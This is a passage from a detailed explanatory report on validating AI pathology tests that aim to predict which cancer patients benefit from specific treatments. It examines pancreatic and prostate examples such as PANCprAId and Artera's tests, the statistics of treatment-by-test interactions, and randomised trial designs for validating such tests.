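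| | MULTIPL | Valar Labs test | PANCprAId |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Advanced cancer | Advanced cancer | After surgery |
| Gemcitabine regimen | With nab-paclitaxel | Gemcitabine-based | Gemcitabine alone |
| Development | 268 from COMPASS | 178 from two centres | 231 from several hospitals |
| Model fixed beforehand | Earlier version already tried in PASS-01 | Yes, with cut-off | Not stated in abstract |
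| Validation | 160, randomised | 299, not randomised | 313, randomised |
| Interaction | Not significant for progression | p < 0.001 for next treatment or death | p = 0.003 for relapse or death |
| Funding | Stand Up To Cancer helped fund PASS-01 | Company, charity and hospital network | Charity and public institute |

The two tests for advanced cancer can't be fairly ranked by their p-values. The Valar Labs test has not been put through the kind of check that MULTIPL failed, and we don't know how MULTIPL would have performed in a weighted analysis of a cohort. The tumour-type result reversed between COMPASS and PASS-01, which is a reason to expect effects found in cohorts for these drugs to shrink somewhat in randomised trials.

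Besides a good model, PANCprAId had a trial with twice as many patients as PASS-01, and one arm of that trial received only gemcitabine. A marker of gemcitabine sensitivity can more easily predict response to gemcitabine alone than to gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, which may control tumours that resist gemcitabine. PANCprAId's success therefore doesn't show that it could choose between the two combinations for advanced cancer.

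The way the developers trained the models probably also mattered. Training for PANCprAId and the Valar Labs test started from the difference between regimens, whereas training for the 2025 version of MULTIPL started from disease control. By August 2026 MULTIPL was producing treatment recommendations and used slides, unlike the earlier fused model. The team had therefore changed it after seeing how a previous version did in PASS-01, but any advantage this gave MULTIPL was not enough.

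### Many tests on the same trial

Developers repeatedly use the few randomised trials that have stored tissue. At least four sets of results come from PRODIGE-24, including those for PANCprAId and for Pancreas-View, a set of gene-activity signatures for the individual drugs. *PA6 meta analysis*, by Wong, Bourega and colleagues, included the trial to study a slide model that forecasts recurrence. A fourth study, of tumour genes and subtypes, found that most of its markers did not predict which regimen was better. The ASCO Post covered it in *Genomic Profiles and Adjuvant Chemotherapy Outcomes in Resected Pancreatic Cancer*.

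The first problem with reuse is false positives. Researchers have tried at least six markers for treatment selection in PASS-01. If six unrelated markers were all useless, the chance that at least one would show an interaction at p < 0.05 would be about 26%, and higher if researchers looked at several outcomes. A standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. PANCprAId's p-value of 0.003 would remain significant after this correction for up to 16 tests, which counts in its favour. But the correction requires a count of all the tests tried, including unpublished ones.

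Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. In PASS-01 an interaction reaches significance only if one group's hazard ratio is about half the other's or less. If the true ratio between the two hazard ratios were 0.7, every significant result in the test's favour would overstate the effect.

Separate findings can look like independent confirmation when they come from the same patients. MULTIPL's scores correlated with PurIST's at 0.63, so a chance difference between the patients in the arms of PASS-01 would bias both results in the same direction. The same problem arises in development, because COMPASS provided data for training MULTIPL, for part of the validation of the Valar Labs test and for the digital twin model. Agreement among these three would be weaker evidence than agreement among tests based on three separate groups of patients.

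The definition of a "match" can also mix prognosis into the result. Khan and colleagues report that patients in PRODIGE-24 whose tumours Pancreas-View classed as sensitive to the regimen they received had a median disease-free survival of 50.0 months on FOLFIRINOX and 33.7 months on gemcitabine. Mismatched patients, and those whose tumours it classed as resistant to every drug, had about 11 months. A tumour that resists every drug has a poor prognosis in either arm, so a comparison that includes those patients in only one group partly measures how aggressive the disease is.

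Knox and colleagues propose that developers compare their signatures blindly on the PASS-01 data. In the strictest version, developers would submit their predictions without seeing any outcomes, and someone else would score all the tests under one plan. This would address the tuning and the unpublished failures but not the shortage of patients. For that, Knox and colleagues suggest combining PASS-01 with other data sets.

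*Modified Fluorouracil, Leucovorin, Irinotecan, and Oxaliplatin or S-1, Irinotecan, and Oxaliplatin* describes one candidate, the Japanese trial GENERATE. The trial randomised 527 patients, 351 of them between the same two regimens. Median survival was 17.0 months on gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel and 14.0 months on modified FOLFIRINOX. If the investigators kept enough biopsies, combining the two trials would give a good chance of detecting hazard ratios of about 0.77 in one group and 1.3 in the other.

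## Archived slides from finished randomised trials: prostate cancer tests

Prostate cancer progresses so slowly that a new trial of a treatment-selection test might finish after the test has gone out of use. Metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body) can appear 15 years after radiotherapy. But research groups ran large randomised trials of prostate radiotherapy in the 1990s and kept many of the biopsy slides. Developers can run an AI test on those slides and compare its results with the patients' recorded outcomes.

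Beaufils and colleagues used archived-slide analysis when they tried PANCprAId in PRODIGE-24. In this method, researchers lock the model, scan the stored slides and score every patient without knowing their treatment or outcome. They then add the treatment and outcome records and test for an interaction between score and treatment. Because treatment was randomised, confounding by indication can't explain the result.

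### Conditions for reusing a finished trial

Many oncologists distrust any study that looks back at old samples. Simon, Paik and Hayes (2009), in *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers*, argued that the label "retrospective" covers two very different things. One is a study of whatever samples happened to be in the freezer, with no written plan. The other uses samples from a randomised trial and follows a plan that the researchers wrote before they ran the test. They call the better kind "prospective–retrospective" and attach four conditions to it:

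- Samples must exist for enough patients to represent the whole trial. As a rough guide, they suggest at least two-thirds.
- The test must give the same result on archived tissue as it would on fresh tissue, and the people who run it must not know the patients' treatments or outcomes.
- The researchers must write the full analysis plan beforehand and evaluate one completely defined test, with its weights and cut-offs fixed.
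- The result must hold up in at least one more trial of similar design, with the same test.

They also revised a widely used scale that grades the evidence for a tumour marker:

| Where the samples come from | Level of evidence |
|---|---|
| A new trial designed to test the marker | I |
| A finished trial, with a consistent result in another trial | I |
| A finished trial, with no second trial or an inconsistent one | II |
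| A registry of patients on usual care | II if two or more later studies agree, otherwise III |
| Samples that happened to be available | IV or V |

By this scale, PANCprAId has level II evidence at best, because only one randomised trial supports it.

Simon and colleagues give one example of success and one of failure. Archived samples from large randomised trials showed that cetuximab and panitumumab, two antibody drugs for bowel cancer, don't help patients whose tumours have a mutation in the KRAS gene. More than one trial found this, and doctors now check KRAS before prescribing either drug. In breast cancer, an analysis of nearly 1,500 archived samples suggested that the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel did not help patients with one common type of tumour. A second trial of similar design did not confirm this, and the question stayed open.

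A good plan can't remove one weakness: like PASS-01, most finished trials are too small to detect an interaction reliably.

Slides suit archived analysis better than most samples because pathologists stain a slide of nearly every tumour for diagnosis, and scanning it uses up no tissue. Gene tests, by contrast, use up the sample. *Prediction of benefit from docetaxel chemotherapy for HR-positive breast cancer*, a study of the French trial PACS-01, measured a second gene signature on RNA left over from an earlier test.

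This convenience also creates a risk, because a developer can try a hundred models on the same scanned slides in a week, whereas a laboratory using the last of a patient's RNA can run only one test. The written plan therefore matters more for slide tests than for the gene tests that Simon and colleagues mostly had in mind.

### A marker that failed in the second trial

The best-known warning about relying on a single trial comes from lung cancer. The protein ERCC1 helps cells repair DNA damage caused by the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, so tumours that lack it should be more sensitive to the drug. In 2006 Ken Olaussen and colleagues stained 761 archived tumours from a randomised trial of cisplatin-based chemotherapy versus no chemotherapy after surgery. Among patients whose tumours lacked ERCC1, those who had chemotherapy died at 0.65 times the rate of those who did not. Among patients whose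 tumours had the protein, the rate was 1.14 times as high with chemotherapy as without. The interaction p-value was 0.009, and the result matched the expected biology.

In 2013 Luc Friboulet and colleagues looked for the same effect in 494 patients from two other randomised trials and did not find it. They then restained samples from the original trial with a newer batch of the same antibody and got different results from those of 2006. None of the 16 antibodies they tried could pick out the one form of ERCC1 that repairs the damage.

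The 2006 study would not have met two of the conditions that Simon and colleagues later set, because its 761 tumours came from about 40% of the trial's 1,867 patients and the staining turned out not to be reproducible. For an AI test, a changed scanner or stain is the equivalent of a changed antibody.

### Artera's test for short-term hormone therapy

Prostate cancer cells depend on testosterone and related hormones. Hormone therapy, or androgen deprivation therapy, suppresses these hormones, and adding it to radiotherapy improves outcomes on average. But most men with cancer confined to the prostate never develop metastases after radiotherapy alone. Hormone therapy can cause hot flushes and loss of libido, muscle and bone, and it may harm the heart and brain. Doctors mostly use prognosis to decide who should have it.

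Artera, a Californian company, worked with NRG Oncology, the research network that now holds the old trials' slides, to develop a test for deciding whether to use hormone therapy. The FDA authorised the company's ArteraAI Prostate software in 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) first trained a network to represent tissue, using more than 2.5 million small image patches from four trials and no outcome data. They then trained a second network on 2,024 men, using their slide features, clinical data and treatment as inputs and time to distant metastasis as the outcome.

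In the second stage, the developers tried to separate benefit from risk. Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*, had already built a prognostic model of the same general design, trained to rank men by their chance of a bad outcome. Spratt and colleagues instead trained theirs on the difference that hormone therapy makes, and called its output score delta. A feature that raises a man's risk equally with and without hormone therapy should have little effect on delta, because it cancels out of the difference. They labelled the top third of delta scores positive because that cut-off gave the largest gap in treatment effect among men they had set aside for tuning, and because it produced groups of a useful size.

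The training data were weaker than "randomised trials" suggests, because none of the men had been randomised to have hormone therapy or not. All the men who had it came from RTOG 9910, which compared 16 weeks of hormone therapy with 36, and all the men who had none came from RTOG 0126, which compared two radiation doses. The network could therefore have learned differences between the trials' patients, radiation doses or slides. This may have made the test worse, but it can't explain a good result in a third trial that did randomise hormone therapy.

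That third trial was RTOG 9408, which assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy. Spratt and colleagues had usable slides from 1,594 men. Over 15 years, hormone therapy lowered the rate of distant metastasis overall, with a hazard ratio of 0.64. Many of these men died of something else before any metastasis, so the analysis used a hazard ratio that accounts for competing causes of death. The last column of the table shows the results calculated for a purely prognostic test, assuming hormone therapy had that same relative effect in everyone.

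| Test result | Men | Metastasis, radiotherapy alone | Metastasis, with hormone therapy | Expected with hormone therapy if the test were only prognostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 4.8% |

If the test were only prognostic, the benefit would have been about 5 percentage points in men who tested positive and 2.6 in men who tested negative. The actual benefits were 10.5 and 0.5 points, so most of the gap between the groups comes from a difference in the treatment's relative effect. The hazard ratio was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63) in positive men and 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) in negative men. Spratt and colleagues report an interaction p-value of 0.01 in the preprint, and a rough calculation from the two confidence intervals gives a similar value.

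The comparisons within each arm also fit a predictive test. Among men on radiotherapy alone, positive men developed metastases at 1.93 times the rate of negative men. Among men who also had hormone therapy, the rate in positive men was 0.72 times that in negative men, although that difference could be chance. In the interaction equation, e^b is 1.93 and e^c is about 0.37. The test therefore has some prognostic value. PSA (a blood marker of prostate cancer), tumour stage and risk group were similar in the two groups, and a slightly smaller share of positive men had a Gleason score of 7 (24% against 30%), so the positive men were not simply those whom doctors would already have called high-risk.

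### How far the RTOG 9408 result goes

Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men with intermediate-risk cancer in the trial did not benefit from hormone therapy, but the data are less definite. In test-negative men, the confidence interval for the absolute benefit runs from 2.8 percentage points of harm to 3.7 percentage points of benefit. Their 15-year risk of dying from prostate cancer was 5.3% with hormone therapy and 6.5% without it. A man who fears metastasis more than hot flushes might reasonably accept treatment for a benefit of that size. The evidence for treating test-positive men is stronger, since about ten of them would need hormone therapy to prevent one metastasis.

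The test also showed no significant interaction for overall survival (p = 0.23) or for metastasis-free survival (p = 0.31), which counts deaths from any cause as well as metastases. Spratt and colleagues explain that 78% of the deaths were not from prostate cancer, so these outcomes mostly measure other illnesses. This is a good reason not to train the test on them. The benefit shown so far is in metastasis and death from prostate cancer, and nobody has shown that choosing treatment with the test makes men live longer.

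The slides came from 81% of the trial's 1,974 eligible men, above the two-thirds guide. The 380 men without slides were split about evenly between the arms, but 17% of them had a very low PSA, compared with 9% of the men with slides. This probably matters little for the interaction.

The age of the trial matters more. Men in RTOG 9408 received 66.6 gray of radiation, while modern courses deliver the equivalent of nearly 80. Higher doses eradicate more cancers in the prostate, so hormone therapy may add less, and the trial can't show whether men who test positive would still benefit more from it than men who test negative. Grading has also changed. A third of the men were classed as low-risk then, but Spratt and colleagues argue that many would be classed as intermediate-risk today. The results were similar when they left out the high-risk men.

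One type of scanner produced all the images. The 2026 review *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* calls such AI studies promising but not fully ready for use, partly because archived trial slides may not reflect how ordinary hospitals process and scan tissue.

An earlier version of the test complicates the claim that RTOG 9408 was untouched. At a 2022 conference, Spratt, Sun and colleagues, in *An AI-derived digital pathology-based biomarker to predict the benefit of androgen deprivation*, reported a model that they had also locked before validating it on RTOG 9408:

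| | Conference version, 2022 | Journal version, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Men in training | 3,935 from four trials | 2,024 from two trials |
| Men in validation | 1,719 | 1,594 |
| Test-positive | 39% | 34% |
| Hazard ratio, positive men | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Hazard ratio, negative men | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Interaction p-value | 0.0021 | 0.01 |

The journal version leaves out the two trials that mainly enrolled high-risk men, because the test is for men at intermediate risk. The change is sensible and the p-value rose, so there is no sign that anyone adjusted the model to improve the result. But the team had seen how one version performed in RTOG 9408 before settling on the next. The agreement between the versions is also not a replication, because both analyses used largely the same men.

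The journal article states that "independent biostatisticians", identified by their initials, carried out the validation. Both are among the nine of 28 named authors who list Artera as their affiliation, and the company helped to fund the study alongside the US National Cancer Institute. The statisticians may well have been independent of the people who built the model, but not of the company that sells it. The PACS-01 researchers arranged this better by having statisticians from UNICANCER, the French trial group, write the plan and run the analysis, and the laboratory never saw the outcomes.

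### Long-term hormone therapy

Men with high-risk prostate cancer usually have hormone therapy for two or three years. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, describe a second Artera test, for deciding which of these men need treatment for that long. They trained it on six NRG trials and validated it on 1,192 men from RTOG 9202, which compared 4 and 28 months of hormone therapy, both given with radiotherapy.

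In the 66% of men who tested positive, the longer course had a hazard ratio for distant metastasis of 0.55 (0.41 to 0.73). In men who tested negative, it was 1.06 (0.61 to 1.84). The 15-year risk of metastasis was 14 percentage points lower with the longer course in men who tested positive, and the same with either course in men who tested negative.

Part of that 14-point gap is prognostic, since positive men developed metastases at 2.35 times the rate of negative men whatever treatment they had. The claim that the test is predictive therefore depends on whether the two hazard ratios differ, and the interaction p-value was 0.04. Based on the published confidence intervals, the hazard ratio in positive men is about 0.52 times the one in negative men. The plausible range is 0.28 to 0.97, and the upper end is close to no difference. Even if the true effect equals the estimate, a second trial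 of the same size would reach p < 0.05 only about 54% of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that about a third of men with high-risk cancer could "safely be spared" the additional 24 months. "Safely" is too strong, because the confidence interval for men who tested negative includes a 39% reduction in the rate of metastasis. The test could also lead to longer treatment for some men. Armstrong notes in Urology Times' *AI biomarker predictive of long-term ADT benefit in patients with prostate cancer* that about 43% of intermediate-risk men tested positive and might benefit from a longer course than they now get.

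The developers had also used outcomes from RTOG 9202 to train the 2022 version of the short-term test.

### Abiraterone in the STAMPEDE trials

Abiraterone blocks the body's production of testosterone more completely than standard hormone therapy does. STAMPEDE, a British and Swiss programme of trials, tested it in men whose cancer had not visibly spread but was at very high risk of doing so. *Abiraterone acetate and prednisolone with or without enzalutamide* (Attard, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) combined two of its trials, with 1,974 men in total. Adding abiraterone to three years of hormone therapy lowered the rate of metastasis or death (hazard ratio 0.53). Within two years, 37% of men given abiraterone had a severe side effect, compared with 29% on standard treatment, and the gap was wider in the trial that also added another drug, enzalutamide.

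Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, ran an Artera model on the slides. Unlike the two hormone therapy tests, this model was prognostic and had not been trained to predict benefit from any drug. The researchers split the men at the 75th percentile of the score and compared metastasis-free survival at five years. The last column again gives the result expected if abiraterone had the same relative effect (a hazard ratio of about 0.70) in both groups.

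| Risk score | Men | Standard treatment | With abiraterone | Expected with abiraterone if the test were only prognostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter of scores | 268 | 62% | 81% | 72% |
| The rest | 869 | 82% | 84% | 87% |

The hazard ratio was 0.47 (0.31 to 0.70) in the top group and 0.83 (0.63 to 1.09) in the others, with an interaction p-value of 0.02. Men in the top group gained 19 points and the others gained 2. If the score were only prognostic, the gains would have been about 10 and 5 points, so most of the gap appears to come from a difference in the treatment's relative effect.

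A purely prognostic score can also produce some of that relative gap, because metastasis-free survival counts deaths from heart disease, other cancers and other causes that abiraterone can't prevent. Suppose the drug halved the rate of metastasis in every man, and 2 men in 100 died of other causes each year. In a high-risk group with 8 metastases per 100 men a year, total events would fall from 10 to 6, a hazard ratio of 0.60. In a lower-risk group with 2 metastases per 100 men a year, they would fall from 4 to 3, a hazard ratio of 0.75. These invented rates would give five-year metastasis-free survival of about 61% and 82% on standard treatment, almost the same as in the trials. This effect could account for perhaps 40% of the interaction that Parker and colleagues observed.

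According to OncoDaily's *STAMPEDE Updates* (2026), a summary of the paper, the pattern also appeared for death from prostate cancer, which other causes of death should not dilute in this way. It did not appear for time to distant metastasis, where the difference ought to be clearest if the score really identified tumours that are more sensitive to abiraterone.

The choice of cut-off is a more serious problem. Parker and colleagues describe the 75th percentile as previously established, but it came from an earlier analysis of STAMPEDE that Nicholas James, one of the investigators, presented in 2025. According to UroToday's *ASCO 2025* (2025), the model's existing cut-offs put 89% of the men in the high-risk group, so they were useless for choosing among these patients. The researchers then searched a grid of cut-offs for the one that optimised the benefit from abiraterone, and the 75th percentile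 performed best. James listed this as a limitation. In The ASCO Post's *Nicholas D. James, PhD, FRCP, MBBS, on Using AI to Identify Benefit* (2025), he describes the search a little differently, saying they looked for the cut-off that best separated men by prognosis.

In either case, the team found and tested the cut-off in the same trial, STAMPEDE, so although the model was locked, the rule for turning its score into a treatment recommendation was not independent of the data. Trying five cut-offs on a useless score would give up to a 10% chance of at least one interaction with p ≤ 0.02. Researchers have also examined many other possible markers in STAMPEDE patients. J&J Medical Connect, an information service of the company that sells abiraterone, lists gene-activity classifiers, loss of the PTEN gene, receptor changes in the blood, calcium in the arteries and muscle mass, among others.

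Missing slides are also a concern, more so than in RTOG 9408. The analysis covers 1,137 of the 1,974 men (58%), which is below the two-thirds guide. The overall effect in these men (a hazard ratio of about 0.70) was also much weaker than the effect Attard and colleagues found in the whole trial (0.53). For both figures to be right, the hazard ratio among the 837 men without a score must have been about 0.3. Differences in statistical adjustment might explain a little of this gap, but it is too wide for chance alone to explain. Some of the men without slides may have had low scores and gained a great deal from abiraterone. If so, the conclusion that three-quarters of men gain little would be wrong.

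James told The ASCO Post that abiraterone was not available in England for men at this stage, and that his team would present the results to the health service as a way to fund the drug for only a quarter of them while keeping almost all of the survival benefit. The 2026 figures don't quite support "almost all". Among the men with slides, abiraterone would prevent about 51 cases of metastasis or death by five years in the top quarter and about 17 in the rest, so treating only the top quarter would lose about a quarter of the benefit. That could still be better than treating nobody.

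In the model's favour, OncoDaily reports that the clinical risk factors alone showed no significant interaction with treatment, and that the image supplied about 77% of the model's ability to predict benefit. James adds that gene-activity profiles of the same tumours predicted prognosis but not benefit from abiraterone. A second trial could show whether the slides contain information that the gene-activity profiles lack, but James acknowledged that there are few comparable randomised trials on which to test the model.

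### Randomised data do not make a test predictive

Random allocation lets researchers measure the interaction between a test result and a treatment, but they still have to measure it, and it may be zero. An AI test can therefore use data from a randomised trial and still be purely prognostic. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, a statement from the German Society of Radiation Oncology, lists an example from RTOG 9902, a trial of chemotherapy after radiotherapy. Among 318 men, a high score on a slide-based AI model was associated with 2.33 times the rate of distant metastasis. This result helps predict risk but doesn't show which men benefited from the chemotherapy.

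The breast cancer model that Gil Shamai and colleagues validated on slides from TAILORx shows how easily readers can mistake a prognostic result for a predictive one. The model predicts the Oncotype DX score, which measures recurrence risk, not benefit from treatment. Chemotherapy seemed to help premenopausal women with a high AI result more than postmenopausal women with a low one. A rough comparison of the two hazard ratios gives a p-value of about 0.03, similar to the interaction p-values for Artera's tests.

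But this p-value doesn't test the AI model, because the two groups of women also differ in menopausal status. Chemotherapy often shuts down the ovaries of premenopausal women, which lowers their oestrogen and may slow a hormone-sensitive cancer. That could produce the difference even if the AI result were irrelevant. Artera's analyses at least avoid this error, because they compare all the men who tested positive with all those who tested negative.

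### Evidence under modern radiation doses

RTOG 0815 is closer than RTOG 9408 to the choice men now face, because it randomly assigned men with intermediate-risk cancer to modern, higher-dose radiotherapy with or without short-term hormone therapy. NRG Oncology (2026) scheduled the trial's long-term results for presentation on 27 September 2026 at the annual meeting of the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO).

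Two days later, according to ASTRO's programme, Angela Jia presented an analysis of the trial's archived tissue using Decipher, a commercial test that measures the activity of 22 genes in the tumour. The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) reports that the test can identify the men more likely to benefit from adding hormone therapy, and describes the evidence as level 1B, both prognostic and predictive. This is the first sign that a tissue test may still show which men are more likely to benefit when they receive up-to-date radiotherapy.

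The public summary gives no hazard ratios, absolute benefits or interaction p-value, so readers can't tell whether the difference in benefit is relative or only absolute. On the scale of Simon and colleagues, an analysis of archived samples counts as level I evidence only when a second trial gives a consistent result, so a single analysis of RTOG 0815 would be level II.

Researchers could evaluate Artera's short-term test in the same trial, since the test needs only scanned slides and clinical data. The trial makes almost the same comparison as RTOG 9408, in the kind of men the test is for, so a clear interaction would meet the replication condition and answer the question about radiation dose. A weak result would be harder to interpret. A second trial would need about 145 metastases for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the published one. RTOG 9408 had roughly 125 by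 15 years, and a newer trial with better radiotherapy and shorter follow-up may not reach 145.

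## Randomised trial designs that can validate a treatment-selection test

Researchers can use archived slides to validate a treatment-selection test only if an earlier trial compared the right treatments and recorded enough relapses or deaths. When no such trial exists, *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* (McShane, 2012) suggests either running a new trial designed around the test or combining several finished trials. The five main designs for new trials differ in which patients researchers randomise and what they assign at random, and these choices determine what the result can prove.

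### Test-stratified trials: everyone is tested and everyone is randomised

In a test-stratified trial, every patient has the test and is then randomised to one of two treatments, whatever the result. Each treatment is therefore given to both test-positive and test-negative patients, which provides the four groups needed to estimate the treatment-by-test interaction. This design is the most direct way to find out whether a test is predictive, and it also shows how prognostic the test is.

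*Clinical Trial Designs for Predictive Marker Validation in Cancer Treatment Trials*, by Sargent, Conley and colleagues, describes two ways to analyse a randomised trial of a treatment-selection test. Researchers can compare the treatments separately within each group defined by the test result, or they can check whether the treatment's effect differs between the groups. If treatment A looks better in one group and treatment B in the other, but neither difference is significant, separate comparisons leave the test's usefulness unclear.

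Polley, Korn and Freidlin (2019), in *Phase III Precision Medicine Clinical Trial Designs*, nevertheless favour comparing the treatments separately in positive and negative patients, with safeguards. The simplest version compares them in positive patients first, and in negative patients only if that result is significant. The Marker Sequential Test adds a comparison in all patients, at a very strict threshold, if the result in positive patients is not significant. Polley and colleagues warn against a popular alternative that compares the treatments in positive patients and in everyone, but not in negative patients alone. A large benefit in positive patients can make the overall result significant even if the drug does nothing for the rest. In their example, where half the patients are positive, this design would recommend a drug that does not help negative patients to them 69% of the time,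 compared with 2.5% for the Marker Sequential Test.

Whether to use separate tests in each group or an interaction test depends on the trial's purpose. Polley and colleagues consider new drugs, for which doctors need to know whether the drug works in each group. An AI test that chooses between two established treatments is based on the claim that their relative merits differ between patients, so the trial should test the interaction. Separate tests could mislead here, as the subgroup p-values did in PASS-01.

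### Enrichment trials: only test-positive patients are randomised

In an enrichment trial, investigators test every patient but randomise only those who test positive to either the new treatment or the standard one. The others return to usual care. In the trial of vemurafenib for melanoma with a BRAF mutation, investigators screened 2,107 patients to enrol 675.

A trial is much smaller if it leaves out patients whom the drug can't help. Simon (2014) calculates in *Biomarker based clinical trial design* that if a quarter of patients test positive and the drug does nothing for the others, a trial that ignored the test would have to randomise about 16 times as many people as one that enrolled only positive patients. If the drug is half as effective in negative patients as in positive ones, the trial that ignored the test would need only about 2.6 times as many.

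An enrichment trial, which enrols only test-positive patients, can show that the drug works in those patients, but not that the test is needed to choose them. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by 40% in everybody, and the "test" is a coin toss. A trial that enrolled only patients who tossed heads would succeed. *Evidence for Treatment-by-Biomarker interaction for FDA-approved Oncology Drugs* reports that European and US regulators acknowledge that when a drug's approval rests on such trials, it makes sense to limit the drug to positive patients, but the limit does not mean the biomarker is a good one. Novacescu and colleagues describe a blood test for bladder cancer whose enrichment trial has the same limitation. About one in nine patients whose test stayed negative relapsed within two years, and because none of the negative patients had immunotherapy, nobody knows whether it would have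 helped them.

Polley and colleagues advise researchers to match the design to the strength of the evidence for the marker, and to reserve enrichment for markers with compelling evidence that only positive patients benefit. AI tests rarely have such evidence, because it usually comes from understanding how a drug works. Simon observed that the predictive markers for successful cancer drugs had generally measured a single gene or protein, and that developers seldom used scores combining many measurements to predict response to a particular drug. Sargent and colleagues urge caution even when the mechanism is known, because for some targeted drugs the amount of the target in the tumour had turned out to be unrelated to whether the drug worked.

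### Strategy trials: patients are randomised to test-guided or usual care

A strategy trial randomises patients to have their doctor choose treatment with or without the test, rather than to a particular drug. In the simplest form, patients in the test-guided arm get the new drug if they test positive and the standard drug if they test negative, while everyone in the other arm gets the standard drug.

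A strategy trial, which compares test-guided treatment with the standard drug for everyone, is inefficient because negative patients get the standard drug in both arms. They add random variation and no information about the test. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* (Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen, 2017) gives a formula from Freidlin, McShane and Korn for this inefficiency. If a share k of patients is positive, the logarithm of the hazard ratio between the arms shrinks to k times its value in positive patients, and the number of events needed grows by a factor of 1/k². With a quarter of patients positive, a strategy trial needs 16 times as many events as an enrichment trial of the same drug.

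The simple form can also make a useless test look effective. If the new drug is better for everyone, the test-guided arm will do better even if the test is worthless, because only that arm gives anyone the new drug. Sargent and colleagues describe a version in which patients in the unguided arm are randomised again, between the two drugs. This fixes the problem but makes the difference between the arms even smaller, because about half of the unguided patients get the better drug by chance.

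Their example compares two chemotherapy combinations for advanced colon cancer, one of them containing fluorouracil. The marker is thymidylate synthase, an enzyme that fluorouracil blocks. They assumed that patients with low levels would live a median of 20 months on the fluorouracil combination and 16 on the other, and those with high levels 12 and 14 months respectively. Although these differences are substantial, median survival would be 16.5 months if the marker guided treatment and 15 if it did not. The modified strategy trial would need 4,629 deaths for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. A test-stratified trial would need 1,220 to detect the interaction, or 2,549 to compare the drugs separately in each group.

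Strategy trials are more attractive when a test chooses among many treatments. Sargent and colleagues mention an ovarian cancer trial that compared a laboratory assay with the doctor's own choice among 11 regimens, a question that no simple interaction test could handle. A strategy trial also measures the effects of what happens in practice, including delays and doctors ignoring the result. The drawback, Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) write in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, is that a disappointing result may mean that the test was inaccurate, that doctors used it badly, or that the treatments did not work.

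### De-escalation trials: test-low patients are randomised to omit treatment

Some tests are meant to identify patients who can safely skip a treatment that most people now receive. A de-escalation trial randomises patients with low scores to have the treatment or go without it. Patients with high scores are treated as usual, often outside the trial.

A trial can't prove that two options are identical, so investigators who hope to find little or no difference fix a non-inferiority margin in advance. This margin is the largest loss they would accept. The trial succeeds if the confidence interval for the difference rules out any larger loss.

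The margin largely determines the size of the trial. Suppose 5% of low-score patients relapse within five years with or without treatment. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 3 percentage points, a trial needs about 1,650 patients. For the same chance of ruling out a loss of 1 point, it needs about 14,900.

A wide margin can make the result nearly meaningless. In the first section's example of a purely prognostic test, the drug lowered low-risk patients' chance of relapse from 4% to 3%. A trial with a 3-point margin could declare omission acceptable even though patients who skipped the drug lost all of its benefit. Omission might still be sensible, since many people would decline chemotherapy for a 1-point gain, but the trial report should state that patients who skip the drug give up a small benefit.

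This example also shows that a de-escalation trial can succeed with a test that is not predictive. Low-risk patients have little to gain from any drug, so a good prognostic test is enough. The result would support withholding treatment from those patients, but it would not show that their tumours resist the drug.

Careless conduct is a particular danger in de-escalation trials. If patients assigned to go without the drug take it anyway, the two arms look more alike, which helps the trial succeed. In an ordinary trial, patients who don't follow their assigned treatment make it harder to show a difference.

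### Disagreement trials: patients are randomised when the test and current practice conflict

In a disagreement trial, each patient has both the usual clinical assessment and the new test. If both point to the same treatment, the patient gets it. If they conflict, the patient is randomly assigned to follow one or the other. MINDACT, a breast cancer trial, used this design to compare a gene test with standard clinical assessment.

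This design randomises only patients for whom the test and current practice would lead to different treatments, so it avoids the dilution of a strategy trial, in which some patients would get the same treatment in either arm. If the test and current practice conflict in 30% of patients and the trial needs to randomise 1,000 of them, it would have to test about 3,300 people. A strategy trial that randomised everyone would need about 11,000 to detect the same effect, assuming similar event rates.

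Patients whose test result favours treatment when the doctor would have withheld it need a separate analysis from patients with the reverse conflict. Hot and colleagues point out that following the new test may be wise in one group but not the other. If a drug helps everyone, for example, following the test will look right when it leads to more treatment and wrong when it leads to less. Averaging the two groups could give an effect near zero and hide this difference.

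Doctors also know that the two methods disagree about every randomised patient, which may change how they manage her. When comparing two laboratory tests, researchers can avoid this by running both on everyone and randomising which result the doctor sees. Hot and colleagues call this random disclosure. It would suit a comparison of an AI test with a gene test, but not a comparison with clinical judgement, because the doctor already knows the tumour's stage and grade. A disagreement trial also provides no information about patients for whom the test and current practice agree, even if both are wrong.

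### What an interaction test costs

The precision of a hazard ratio depends on the number of events, such as relapses or deaths, and not directly on the number of patients. The variance of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly 1 divided by the number of events in one arm, plus 1 divided by the number in the other. If a trial has D events, split equally between the arms, the variance is 2/D + 2/D = 4/D, and the standard error is 2/√D.

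A result is significant at the usual 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to get that far, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. Setting ln HR (the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio) equal to 2.8 × √(4/D), ignoring its sign, and solving for D gives

events for a main effect = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

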